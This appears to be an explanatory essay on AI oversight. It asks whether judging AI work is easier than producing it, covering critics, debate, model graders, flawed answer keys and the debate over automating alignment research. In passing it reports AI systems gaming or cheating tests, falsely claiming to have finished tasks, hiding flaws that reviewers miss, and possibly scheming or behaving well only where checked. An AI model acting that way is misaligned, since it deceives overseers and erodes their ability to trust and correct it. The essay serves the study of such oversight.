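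*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) used this method on models that OpenAI had trained to summarise one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a story. Each model chose between its summaries in two ways. It either gave a yes-or-no verdict on whether each summary had a flaw, or described a flaw in words, and a person decided whether the criticism was valid and how serious it was. Both ways selected summaries that were better than the average one. The same was true in four artificial tasks, including 3-SAT puzzles, except where a model could not do the task at all.

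For summaries, the verdicts led to better choices than the written criticisms, and larger models did not narrow this difference. The models could apparently tell that some summaries were poor without being able to say why, like people with tacit knowledge. Saunders and colleagues suggest the less impressive explanation that a model may have recognised the style of a writer whose summaries were often flawed. Such a verdict may well be right, but it doesn't point a human reviewer to any flaw they could check.

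A year later, Peter West and colleagues seemed to find the opposite in *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023). Models that could produce better text or images than people were worse than people at choosing the right answer from a list, or at answering questions about what they had just produced. The two results are compatible, because West and colleagues compared models with people, while Saunders and colleagues compared each model's judging with its own writing.

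*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of gap between judging an answer and producing one. In a factual gap, a model recognises a fact it can't recall, as people do with names. In a computational gap, checking an answer takes less work than finding it, as in 3-SAT. In an aesthetic gap, a model prefers writing that is better than its own. The paper studies factual gaps because facts have definite answers and researchers can control which facts a model reads about.

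Researchers invented 150 facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari, and trained eight open models on ten differently worded sentences about each fact. The models learned to confirm the facts before they could supply them. When the researchers then trained them on unrelated facts, their ability to supply the invented ones collapsed, while their ability to confirm them declined more slowly and levelled off. When the researchers replaced the answers with new ones, the models began to give the new answers but went on confirming the old ones as well.

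This is a serious weakness in a judge, because facts change and new texts rarely mention that older texts are now wrong. Davidson and colleagues found a milder form of this weakness in leading models from OpenAI and Google. The models were worse at rejecting a false claim about a song's place in the American charts if the song had held that place a week earlier or later.

The same study shows how a model can help check answers that it can't reliably recall. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 recalled the score half the time. When shown a proposed score, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones. Suppose two fans disagree about a score and one of them is right. The model will accept only the right score in 70% of cases (0.80 × 0.88) and only the wrong one in 2.4% (0.20 × 0.12). In the remaining cases it will accept both or neither, so the fans will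 at least know not to rely on it.

These figures don't show that the model is better at checking than at recall, because guessing gets half of all yes-or-no questions right but almost never an exact score. The model's average of 84% as a checker is 34 points above guessing, while its recall is nearly 50 points above. For this reason, Davidson and colleagues define a measure that subtracts the guessing rate.

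### Judging answers and listing them

A model that judges single answers well may be unable to list all the acceptable ones. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models short lists of words, along with rules such as "contains a double letter". The models either judged the words one at a time or wrote out every word that fitted the rule. The researchers scored both tasks with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when a model leaves out correct words or includes wrong ones. In one model family, the score for judging rose from 0.60 for the smallest model to 0.77 for the largest, and the score for listing rose from 0.26 to 0.48.

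The models understood the rules. When Chen and colleagues asked them to write each rule as a short program instead, the programs scored about 0.99. The models in the main tests also had to answer immediately. When given time to reason first, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 reduced its gap between judging and listing from 0.26 to 0.01.

Models can recognise when a story is better than the ones they usually write, even though no written rule defines good creative writing. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) had two small open models write several stories for each prompt, compare every pair and choose the overall winner. GPT-5.2, a stronger model, preferred the winners to the small models' ordinary stories. The winners' advantage grew with the number of stories and was greater for the larger of the two models.

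They then used this gap to train the smaller model, with an unchanging copy of itself as the judge. In earlier methods, the judge scores each story against a fixed list of criteria. They found that these scores kept rising after the stories had stopped improving, so they began with one criterion, added another every 100 steps, and gave the newest criterion half the weight. People preferred the trained model's stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time. The model improved without human ratings or a stronger teacher, though a model this small has a lot of room to improve.

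Models that produce better answers also tend to be better judges. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2025) ranked 15 models by how GPT-4o rated their answers, and again by how closely they agreed with GPT-4o about other models' answers. The correlation between the rankings was 0.97 on one set of questions and 0.84 on another.

The figures are probably too high. Liu and colleagues discarded more than half of the comparisons because GPT-4o's preference changed when they swapped the order of the answers, and the correlation was considerably lower with those included. Both rankings also used GPT-4o as the standard, so a model with similar preferences would have ranked high in both. But if the pattern holds, a developer who uses an older, weaker model to check a newer one should expect worse judgments.

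### Critics

A reviewer who gets 400 lines of code has to search all of them for flaws, and if he finds none, he still can't be sure the code has none. Suppose an AI critic tells him that line 212 divides by the number of orders, which is zero on days when the shop is closed. He can then check for that one flaw by reading a few lines, rather than searching all 400 for any flaw.

An AI critic can help a reviewer only if it finds the flaw and can describe it, and the reviewer can tell valid criticisms from invalid ones. People disagree about how often a correct objection is easy to confirm. If the critic raises no objection, that is only weak evidence that the work is sound, because the critic may have missed something.

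Saunders and colleagues ran an early trial of such help. Reviewers read summaries of long passages and listed as many flaws as they could. For half the summaries, they also saw eight criticisms written by a model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. Some summaries came from the same model and some from people. The researchers also asked people to write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw, because training on human approval can reward a model for hiding its mistakes.

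Reviewers found the deliberate flaw 27% of the time without help and 45% of the time with it. With help, they also became harsher about the model's own summaries. The share in which they found something wrong rose from 54% to 78%, and their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. The extra criticisms were about as sound as the rest, since the writers of the misleading summaries considered 71% of the reviewers' criticisms valid with help and 73% without. The reviewers therefore did not seem to be accepting every criticism they saw.

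Even with help, the reviewers missed more than half of the deliberate flaws. The task was also fairly easy, since a reviewer could check a summary against its passage in about ten minutes. The trial therefore shows that a critic can make people more thorough at work they could have done themselves, but people overseeing a more capable AI need more help than that.

In 2024 Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI tried the idea on code with CriticGPT, a model they had trained to find bugs in ChatGPT's programs. It caught more bugs than the contractors the company paid to review code, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones, so they helped mainly by rejecting false alarms.

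People are more likely to accept an AI assistant's mistakes when it gives them a verdict than when it gives them only evidence. In 2025 Rishub Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave people an AI assistant for checking facts in AI-written answers. The assistant made them more accurate overall, but they relied on it too much when it showed its verdict, its confidence and an explanation. They relied on it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence, which they had to judge for themselves.

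### Debate

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI models argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. Each model faces an opponent that can win by exposing its mistakes, unlike a critic working alone. The researchers hoped that telling a convincing lie in a debate would be harder than refuting one.

Most tests of debate deliberately give the judge less information than the debaters. The debaters have read a long story that the judge hasn't, and the judge must choose between two answers to a question about it. In an early test in 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that giving people a written argument for each answer did not make them more accurate.

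Later experiments went better. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues at New York University had skilled people debate over several rounds, quoting from the story. Judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they heard from only one adviser, who argued for the wrong answer in half of the cases. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues replaced the human debaters with AI models. People who judged these debates were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who had neither the story nor any help.

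The quotations probably account for much of this success. Software confirmed that each one came from the story, so the debaters could lie about a passage's meaning but not its wording. As with the critic, the debaters did the searching, so the judge had to weigh a few sentences instead of reading thousands of words.

That advantage may disappear when the judge already has the whole text but can't understand it. Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) had weaker AI models judge debates between stronger ones about stories and subjects such as mathematics and programming. Debate worked better than a single adviser assigned to a random side. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate helped when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but the results were mixed when judge and debaters had the same information. People overseeing a very capable AI will often be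 in the latter situation, with the full proof or program but unable to tell whether it is right.

Judges may also have made up their minds beforehand. In 2025 Salman Rahman and colleagues had people judge factual claims about COVID-19 after hearing either two opposing AI advisers or one. Debate improved accuracy by 10% compared with a single adviser and brought people's confidence closer to their accuracy. It improved accuracy by 15.2% for people with mainstream views but by only 4.7% for sceptics, who most needed to change their minds.

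### Non-experts working with a model

In 2021 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra suggested a way to test such methods before AI outperforms everyone. Researchers pick a task on which a model is better than laypeople but worse than experts. The laypeople do the task with the model's help but without consulting experts, and the experts score the result at the end. The method is called sandwiching because the model's ability lies between that of the laypeople and that of the experts.

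Samuel Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic tried a simple version in 2022. They gave people exam questions from many subjects, and questions about passages too long to read in the time allowed. People who could chat with an unreliable AI model scored much higher than people working alone, and higher than the model by itself. They evidently caught some of its mistakes, even in subjects they hadn't studied.

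A much larger trial in medicine had the opposite result. In 2025 Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford gave 1,298 people descriptions of medical problems and asked what the patient might have and what the patient should do, such as call an ambulance or see a family doctor. Doctors had decided on the correct answers beforehand. Some participants could use one of three AI models, and the rest used whatever they normally would.

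| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| AI models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The people with AI help did no better than those without it, and they often left symptoms out of their messages. The models often mentioned a correct condition alongside wrong ones, and people failed to pick it out. The models dated from 2024, and current ones may ask better questions. Still, a test of the models alone would have missed these problems and suggested that patients could rely on them.

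AI help can also improve people's work while making them worse at judging it. Daniela Fernandes and colleagues (2025) had 246 people use ChatGPT to solve 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test. The participants got about three more right than people do without AI, but they overestimated their own scores by four. Those who knew more about AI were more confident and judged their own performance less accurately. A company that asks reviewers who use AI how sure they are may therefore get misleading answers, especially from those who know the most about AI.

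### Models as graders

A developer can also have a model grade the work instead of people. Models have been poor at predicting which research proposals safety researchers will prefer, but they have become very good at finding definite errors.

Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, who wrote *Verifying the Verifiers* (2026), needed such a grader because their project had used AI to write 1,000 economics papers on the effects of government policies, more than experts had time to review. They classified the errors that these papers can contain, then tested how many such errors different models could detect. On papers with a single error, the first reasoning models found about 30% of the errors in early 2025. The best models of February 2026 found five in six, and in July 2026 OpenAI's Codex 5.6 Sol found 99%. The cost of finding half of the errors fell about 90-fold in a year.

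The models found a smaller share of the errors when a paper contained more than one. Their stated confidence was also too unreliable to show which papers still needed a human reader. The 99% figure covers only the kinds of error in the classification.

Detection rates don't measure how often a grader objects to something that is correct. A grader that flagged every sentence would find every error. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott separately checked whether objections were valid, but those objections came from an earlier model, Codex 5.5, not from the model that found 99% of the errors.

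False alarms matter when AI is used to find mistakes in published research. In November 2026 a widely shared post announced that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 had found 872 major errors in astrophysics papers. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) reports that the astrophysicist Paul Torrey looked at a few of these in papers he knew. The first on the list concerned a paper's statement that its simulations matched observations. Torrey thought the wording was generous but supported by the evidence. The AI's proposed correction relied heavily on a calibration method that astronomers generally avoid. Durrett concludes that experts ended up spending their time correcting the AI's errors.

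The mathematician Alonso Castillo-Ramirez had better results when he used AI to check a few dozen papers in areas that interested him (*Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, 2026). The AI flagged mistakes in five, and he confirmed that all five were real. One was in a paper he co-wrote in 2023, in a calculation he had wondered about for some time.

Neither case gives a reliable false-alarm rate, because Torrey checked only a few of the 872 claims and Castillo-Ramirez had only five flags. But Castillo-Ramirez checked each flag before announcing anything, and in mathematics he could usually expect a definite answer. Whether a simulation "matches" observations depends partly on how good a match astronomers expect.

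### When models write the answer key

Developers also have models write the tests and answer keys used to grade other models. Chen and colleagues found that models that were fairly good at judging programs wrote tests that accepted only 19% to 42% of correct programs. The models had added requirements that weren't in the task.

A second reviewer may overlook an answer missing from an answer key, because noticing it requires thinking of that answer independently, while a wrong item is already there to check. When Chen and colleagues planted both kinds of mistake, models noticed the wrong items six to seven times as often as the omissions. In a set of 43,227 scored items from a deployed system, omissions from the answer keys were ten times as common as wrong inclusions.

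One remedy is to run each set of tests on a program known to be correct and discard the sets that reject it. This reduced false rejections from 58–92% to at most 5%, but only 5–39% of the sets survived. Chen and colleagues rescued many of the others by replacing their expected outputs with those of a correct program. The models had chosen good inputs but miscalculated the correct outputs.

A model grader may also make the same mistakes as the model whose work it grades. Davidson and colleagues compared models from Google and OpenAI on past closing values of the S&P 500 share index. Each was right more than 90% of the time, but their errors coincided more than twice as often as expected by chance.

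Suppose the performer and the grader each fail on 10% of questions. If their failures are unrelated, the grader will fail on 10% of the questions the performer gets wrong. If their failures coincide twice as often as chance predicts, that rises to 20%. Some of the overlap may exist only because certain questions are harder for any model, but it still matters, because the performer most needs checking on hard questions.

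### When the performer overtakes the answer key

Human answer keys also contain mistakes, which matter more as models improve. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), Ansari, Sun and colleagues had physicists review answers that six physics tests had counted as wrong. Only 12 of 250 were physics errors by the model, according to The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (2026). In the rest, the question was unclear, the official answer was wrong or the grader had rejected a correct answer. One grading program gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the official answer was √6P/18, which is the same quantity.

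GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a test of condensed-matter theory rose from 61% to 87% after the physicists corrected the questions and answers. On another test, corrections raised its score from 47% to 79%, but only 116 of the 202 questions remained. In four of the six tests, the physicists reviewed only questions on which the grader had failed all of the model's attempts. They could therefore find correct answers that the grader had rejected but not wrong answers that it had accepted, so the corrected scores may be somewhat too high.

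The clearest case of a model surpassing its answer key is in *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected 50 hard problems with definite, unpublished answers from theoretical physicists. A leading expert in the right speciality would need about a day or less to solve a typical problem without AI. To avoid disputes over notation, they turned the answers into numbers that a model could not easily guess.

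OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first scored in the high eighties, according to Suvrat Raju, one of the researchers, quoted in *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)* (Tabarrok, 2026). Kagan-Kans (2026), in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, reports that the researchers gave the model the experts' solutions and asked it to find its mistakes. It attributed the mistakes to the experts instead. The experts rechecked their calculations and found subtle errors, and once they had corrected these, the model's answers turned out to be right. Its final score was 49 out of 50, at an average cost of under $3 per problem. The problem it missed required an equation that would produce a given curve, and the solution depended on a play on the terms of the question.

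The rise from the high eighties to 98% means about five of the 50 expert answers were wrong, so even a perfect solver would have scored only about 90% at first.

The experts changed their answers only after finding the errors in their own work, so Tabarrok goes a little too far in concluding that the AI's answers had become the ground truth for testing the experts. They had not noticed these errors while solving the problems, but they could confirm them once the model showed them where to look. This is how a critic is supposed to help, and here it helped people who were among the best in their fields but calculated less accurately than the model.

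However, the researchers looked for mistakes only where the model and the expert disagreed. If both had made the same mistake, the answer would have counted as correct and nobody would have had a reason to check it again. Chandra and colleagues note that some of the experts had used AI tools to help solve their problems, which makes shared mistakes more likely.

Andreas Karch, a physicist at the University of Texas who supplied one of the wrong answers, told Kagan-Kans that he now has Astra check one of his old papers every day, and that it returns comments on nearly all of them. He wrote those papers, so he can go back to the calculation and check whether an objection is right. A reader who could not have done the calculation would find it harder to tell whether Karch or Astra had made the mistake.

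## Whether overseers can count on judging being easier than doing

AI companies want AI systems to do much of the research needed to make later AI systems safe. This work is called alignment research because it aims to align what AI systems do with what people want. People would check the results instead of producing them. If judging research is easier than doing it, people could check the work even when the AI is the better researcher, but people who work on AI safety disagree about whether anyone should rely on judging being easier.

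### The argument for delegating and checking

In 2018, Jan Leike and five colleagues at DeepMind assumed that for many tasks, evaluating results is easier than producing them. They proposed training AI assistants to help people evaluate results they can't evaluate alone. Someone judging a fantasy novel might have one assistant summarise the plot and another check the grammar, both simpler jobs than writing a novel. They called this recursive reward modelling because people train the assistants the same way, with help from other assistants that do even simpler jobs.

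By 2022 Leike was leading alignment research at OpenAI. In *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (Leike, 2022), he applied the idea to alignment research itself. People would not have to work out how to control a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. They would only have to build an AI that was good at alignment research, and then check its work. The argument needs four premises:

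1. Judging work is easier than doing it in most fields.
2. Alignment research is one of those fields.
3. Training does not push the AI towards the mistakes that its overseers miss.
4. People can correct the mistakes they miss before these do serious harm.

Leike argues for the first two and accepts the others only with qualifications. He expects that an AI trained on any measure of good research will eventually produce work that looks compelling but is fundamentally flawed, but he hopes the measures will stay useful long enough.

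His evidence for the first premise comes from several fields. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, which would make checking a solution easier than finding one for many formal problems. In spectator sports, most of the audience can tell who is ahead, though few of them could play at that level. Shoppers can compare smartphones that they could not build. Companies spend far less time assessing employees than the employees spend working, and if those assessments were worthless, companies that skipped them should be outperforming the others. A paper for the NeurIPS conference takes perhaps 1,000 hours to write and 12 to review, yet the conference's reviewing committees agree with each other more often than chance.

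Most of these examples show that judging takes less time than doing, or that more people can judge than can do the task, but not that people can recognise work that is better than any they could produce. NeurIPS reviewers, for example, write NeurIPS papers themselves. The smartphone is a better example, because no buyer could make one, but buyers judge a phone mainly by using it.

Leike also grants several exceptions. Signatures and hashed images are easier to make than to check. Buyers can't tell without a laboratory whether a food supplement matches its label, and he notes that such markets often have many poor products. Work designed to deceive may be much harder to judge than honest work. For example, someone who controls the random numbers used in training a model can plant a hidden flaw in it, and a reviewer who has never heard of the trick will miss it. He leaves open how much easier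 judging is when the judge can't test the work. A reviewer who fears that a program will attack the computer it runs on has to judge it only by reading its code, and might find it easier to write a new program.

### Goods that buyers cannot judge

John Wentworth thinks that examples like Leike's come from a biased sample. In the comments on *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (Wentworth, 2022), he argues that people mostly hire others for work that is easy to check, because that is the work they can safely delegate. Easily checked work is therefore what comes to mind when they think of examples of delegation.

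*My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (Wentworth, 2024) argues that even ordinary purchases are hard to judge. Wentworth describes looking at things he has bought for his house, such as a keyboard, a carpet and a refrigerator. He expects that if he researched any one of them thoroughly, he would usually find that it was worse than it should be in some way he had never noticed and would gladly have paid to fix. The manufacturer has no reason to fix it, because other buyers don't notice either.

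His best-known example is the portable air conditioner with a single hose. It blows hot air out of the window, which draws warm outside air in through gaps elsewhere in the house. Someone sitting in front of it feels a cool breeze and may never learn how much of the cooling the warm air cancels. Wentworth and Christiano have argued at length over how bad these machines are.

In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson distinguished goods that buyers can judge before paying, such as a dress, from goods they can judge only by using them, such as tinned tuna. Three years later Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence goods, whose quality buyers can't judge even after using them. One of their examples is the removal of an appendix, because the patient feels the same after the operation whether or not the appendix was diseased.

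Felix Gottschalk, Wanda Mimra and Christian Waibel (2020) tested one such market by sending a patient who needed no treatment to 180 Swiss dentists, 28% of whom recommended treating him. If he had accepted, he would have left with a good filling and no way of knowing that he hadn't needed it. Seeking further opinions helps, because if dentists make this recommendation independently, only about 2% of patients like him would hear it from three dentists in a row.

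Judging can also be hard because people don't know exactly what they want. Wentworth says that even a mathematical proof that a certain refrigerator was the best one for him would not settle the matter, because he couldn't tell whether the proof made the right assumptions about his values. Seeing the result doesn't always help either. If 100 people each make one part of a product that fails, one of them may never find out whether his part caused the failure.

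One reader replied that buyers need only make a good choice in the time they have. Wentworth's purchases meet this standard. His refrigerator may have many flaws he hasn't noticed, but it keeps his food cold, and he couldn't have built a better one. The flaws buyers miss are mostly ones they can live with, because people return a refrigerator that doesn't get cold. His examples are good evidence that people routinely miss flaws in what they buy, but don't show that the flaws people miss in alignment research would be serious.

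### The exchange between Wentworth and Christiano

In a 2022 exchange about Wentworth's post on halting programs, Christiano says that people believe checking work is easier than doing it mainly because of everyday experience, not complexity theory. Reviewing a paper takes less work than writing one. Investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort it took to commit. People can tell that software is useful to them even if they could not have written it.

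He thought the halting example depended on borderline cases. Anyone can make a pile of sand more than six inches tall by making one that is twelve inches tall. If a worker brings him a pile that is barely over six inches, he can ask for a taller one instead of measuring it precisely. Similarly, if he can't tell whether a program will halt, he can send it back.

Wentworth answered that sending work back helps only when the judge realises he doesn't understand it. A dishonest supplier will look for work that seems clear but is wrong. He also thought Christiano's judges had an easy job because nobody expected much of them. Reviewers don't have to catch every error, and hardly anyone would feel competent to review if missing one carried the death penalty. Investigators can let most fraud go. In security, where a single flaw matters, he thought it easier to write a safe program than to verify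 that someone else's is safe.

Christiano pointed out that if an error in a paper carried the death penalty, nobody would be competent to write papers either. He also said that delegation needs only a meaningful chance of catching fraud. An auditor with a 10% chance of noticing each month's theft has a 92% chance of catching someone who steals every month within two years. That is good enough for a company that can survive the thefts before then, but not for one that the first theft would ruin.

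Christiano agreed that it is very hard to verify that an arbitrary program is secure. A reviewer has to check everywhere an attacker could have hidden a flaw. But a second AI can search for flaws, and the reviewer then only has to confirm the ones it finds. Leike makes the same point in a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. Christiano challenged Wentworth to produce a program with a security flaw that is hard to confirm even after someone has explained it.

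Wentworth replied that he would not expect to notice such programs if they existed, and that he would have trouble confirming an example if someone showed him one. The lack of known examples is therefore weak evidence that such programs are rare. He pointed to jury trials, which he called notoriously unreliable. He took this to mean that an ordinary juror may fail to see a flaw in one lawyer's case even after the other lawyer exposes it. Smarter people may have similar trouble with harder arguments.

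Another reader of the exchange doubted that juries show this. Jurors may make mistakes because the court explained the law badly, or because they chose to ignore it. Their mistakes support Wentworth only if they make them after hearing a correct objection and sincerely trying to follow it, and a high overall error rate doesn't show that they do.

In his last reply, Christiano said the question was one of degree, so people could investigate it. They could look for flaws that take one, ten or a hundred hours to confirm. With software they don't have to rely on anyone's opinion, because someone who says a program is vulnerable can prove it by breaking in. He had also looked at entries to the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers write innocent-looking code that secretly misbehaves. Laypeople could recognise these tricks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out.

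Christiano is right that a successful break-in settles an argument about whether software is secure. His contest entries are weaker evidence, because the judges could only give prizes to tricks they understood. The entries he saw were therefore another biased sample of the kind Wentworth complained about. The physicists who confirmed their own errors after GPT-6 Astra pointed them out are better evidence for Christiano's view, though each was a leading expert in the subject of the problem.

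Even if every correct objection were easy to confirm, an overseer would still have to decide when to stop looking for flaws. As another reader pointed out, an AI can keep finding flaws for people to fix, but eventually it will say that there are none left, and people have no easy way to confirm that.

Wentworth has since made his claim more precise. He argues that if people's survival depends on even one property of an AI system that they can't check, such as whether it is strategically deceiving them, they can't safely leave that part of the work to AI, even if most other important properties are easy to check. One of Christiano's colleagues replied that strategic deception takes many forms, some of which people can test for. If they find the simpler forms, they learn that their training methods tend to produce deceptive systems, and can change the methods or stop. This works only if training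 that produces the subtle forms usually produces some of the simple ones too.

### How people judge alignment research

Alignment research might be hard to judge even if most fields are not. Leike argued that this would be bad news whoever did the research, because a person who solved alignment could not convince anyone else that the solution worked. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith (2025) considers a similar argument that if people can recognise good research by the best human researchers, they should be able to recognise equally good research by an AI.

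He answers that people who read a colleague's paper usually have good reason to think the colleague was honestly trying to get things right. They may not have that assurance about an AI, so they have to examine its paper more carefully.

Carlsmith distinguishes judging an output from judging the process that produced it. Most people can't check the equations in a string theory textbook, but they can judge whether it is likely to be accurate by finding out who wrote it. For an AI, judging the process means studying how it behaves on tasks where people can check its work, or examining what happens inside it, and then predicting how it will behave on tasks where they can't. An AI that wanted to mislead people could behave well on the tasks it knew they could check.

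He then divides research into three kinds by how people judge it.

| Kind of research | How people judge it | Example from alignment research |
|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | They see whether a measurement improved | Making a model flatter its users less often |
| "Normal science" | They use experiments, predictions and mathematics | Working out how a model reaches its answers |
| Conceptual research | They think and argue about it | Deciding whether an overall safety strategy would work |

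Carlsmith thinks people have a good record of judging normal science, as the progress of physics and biology shows. He thinks their record is much weaker in conceptual subjects such as philosophy and futurism, because disagreements there last for generations. A new theory isn't conceptual in his sense if experiments can test it, so he would class Einstein's relativity as normal science.

The best evidence that AI can do alignment research concerns tasks people can judge. In Chen, Wen and Kirchner's study, AI agents beat experienced researchers at reducing ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy. Measurements showed which of the agents' ideas worked, so nobody had to decide whether the ideas were promising. But when safety researchers judged written proposals on their own for *TASTE*, they agreed with one another barely more often than by chance.

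This is good evidence for Leike's second premise, but only for problems where someone has already defined a numerical measure of success. A lower score for deception is good news if the test catches the kinds of deception that matter, and whether it does is a conceptual question.

Carlsmith hopes that people can deal with this by automating research in the right order. They would start with empirical work, which they can check, and use it to build AI researchers as good as the best humans. Large numbers of these researchers could then test new ways of judging conceptual work. He is cautiously optimistic that the first stage won't require major conceptual advances that experiments can't test. But he accepts that someone will still have to weigh the combined evidence and decide whether the AI researchers are safe to use, which is partly a conceptual task.

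### Mistakes that reviewers miss

The alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, is more pessimistic. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that the plan could fail even if no AI tried to sabotage it. Developers might follow the plan completely, read a convincing body of research, and release a dangerous system that they believed was safe.

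Bowkis and colleagues use Leike's distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, have clear tests of success on which experts agree. Fuzzy tasks lack such tests, though some are still easy to judge. For example, people rarely misjudge whether a photograph shows a bus, even though nobody can say precisely what makes it show one. Bowkis and colleagues worry about the fuzzy tasks on which human judgment is systematically wrong.

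They think alignment research depends on two such tasks. One is deciding how much a safe experiment reveals about what an AI would do if it had the chance to cause serious harm. The other is combining many uncertain findings into one estimate of the risk. Even work that seems clearly defined involves many small judgments of this kind. For example, an AI that runs automated safety tests has to choose which behaviour to look for, how to set up the situation and what counts as a failure.

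Human researchers make mistakes on these tasks too, but Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why an AI's mistakes would be harder to find. The most important is optimisation pressure, because an AI trained on reviewers' approval learns to avoid only the mistakes they notice.

Suppose 100 of an AI's first 1,000 papers have serious flaws, and reviewers catch 90 of them. Training on the reviews removes the kinds of flaw that reviewers catch, so only ten of the next 1,000 papers have serious flaws, all of kinds that reviewers miss. The research has improved a great deal, but the reviewers now catch nothing and may conclude that no flaws remain. Training adds no flaws in this example, but it will make hidden flaws more common if they also make papers more impressive, for instance by making a method seem to work better than it does.

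AI systems may also make mistakes that no person would, so reviewers don't think to look for them. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an AI that writes a test for scheming (secretly pursuing its own goals) and saves it as "scheming_test.py", a name the AI taking the test can see. That mistake is easy to fix once somebody notices it. Later research might rest on ideas that people can't follow, and there might be so much of it that they have to skim.

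Combining the evidence is hard because findings can share a mistake. Suppose ten papers each test whether a new model is scheming. Each test has a 30% chance of missing scheming when it is present, and never reports scheming when it is absent. If the tests' errors are independent, all ten will miss a scheming model only about six times in a million. Suppose there is also a 10% chance that the papers share a false assumption that would make all ten tests find no scheming in any model. All ten will then miss a scheming model about 10% of the time. Someone who initially thought the model was as likely to be scheming as not, and then read ten reassuring papers, should still put the probability of scheming at about 9%.

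In this example, no single paper has to contain a mistake that a reviewer could find by reading only that paper. Bowkis and colleagues think such links will be common, because copies of one AI may write most of the papers and people with similar training will review them.

They also doubt that existing methods of helping judges would solve this. After breaking a hard question into easier ones, someone must still decide how much each experiment matters, and methods such as debate don't provide a way to combine answers whose errors are related. Developers could instead train an AI on similar tasks that people can judge and hope that its skill carries over, but to check whether it did, they would need to judge the original task.

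These claims rest on argument, because nobody has counted the hidden flaws in a large body of AI research. Most of the failures that Bowkis and colleagues cite from existing models were easy for people to find. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished 29% of the time. The companies could count these cases because no honest success was possible. Human researchers also write to please reviewers, so training makes only a difference of degree. But training can produce work that only looks right to its judges, as it did with the robot hand that only seemed to grasp its object.

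### Mistakes that have to wait for a disaster

Scientists have often judged ideas badly and recovered. In the nineteenth century most physicists believed light travelled through an invisible substance called the ether. Bowkis and colleagues use this case to show that a field can make progress despite poor judgment, because experiments eventually exposed the mistake. They point out that this works less well in fields such as psychology, where ideas are harder to test. Alignment researchers might not discover a mistake in time, because the release of a dangerous AI could be what exposes it.

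In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (Griffin, 2026), Charlie Griffin describes the problem as a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback, and compares it to drug testing. Giving a new drug to patients shows directly whether it works, but it may kill them. Testing it in a dish harms nobody, but the result may not hold for people.

Researchers who want to make AI more useful can get fairly direct and fairly safe feedback by trying an idea and checking whether the model scores better or earns more money. Griffin claims only that measuring the results is usually safe, not that making AI more capable is. Researchers who want to know whether a superintelligence would turn against people can't build one and watch, so they have to use substitutes, such as weaker models or the opinions of human reviewers. If they can't find better substitutes, AI may speed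 up research on AI capabilities much more than research on AI safety.

Automation could also compound mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues examine a plan in which people use each generation of AI to establish that the next is safe. If each judgement has an independent 5% chance of wrongly finding an AI safe, there is a 40% chance of at least one such mistake in ten judgements. After such a mistake, a dangerous AI would help assess its successor.

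Leike considered a case like this in 2022. An AI might design a drug by predicting its effects on the body without being able to explain them. People could run trials, but the trials would miss side effects that took many years to appear. He said people should reject work that comes without evidence they can understand, and accept that this makes the AI less useful. Overseers who follow this rule lose some good work but are much harder to fool, though evidence they understand can still wrongly convince them.

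### Leike's position in 2026

Leike has since moved to Anthropic, and in January 2026 he described himself as more optimistic than ever. In *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026), he reports that simple changes to training had made the company's models much better behaved over the previous year. The main measure was automated auditing, in which one AI tries to provoke another into behaving badly and a third judges what happened.

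He also concedes to the critics that people could still read and understand most of what the models did, and that many current methods will stop working the same way once people can't. He calls this the hard problem of alignment and says it is unsolved. His team had spent much of 2025 looking for better ways to supervise hard fuzzy tasks and had made little progress.

Leike thinks the plan can still succeed, because people only need an AI that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they have reason to trust. They don't have to align a superintelligence themselves. Since alignment research is their own field, they will be able to follow the AI's work. This version of the plan only requires overseers to check work at their own level faster than they could do it. That is much easier than recognising work better than any they could produce, and the NeurIPS example does suggest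 they can do it.

He also thinks researchers can turn much of the field into measurable problems. One of his examples is a measure called performance gap recovered, which tests whether a strong AI can learn well from a weaker teacher:

performance gap recovered = (strong model taught by the weak one − weak model) / (strong model taught with correct answers − weak model)

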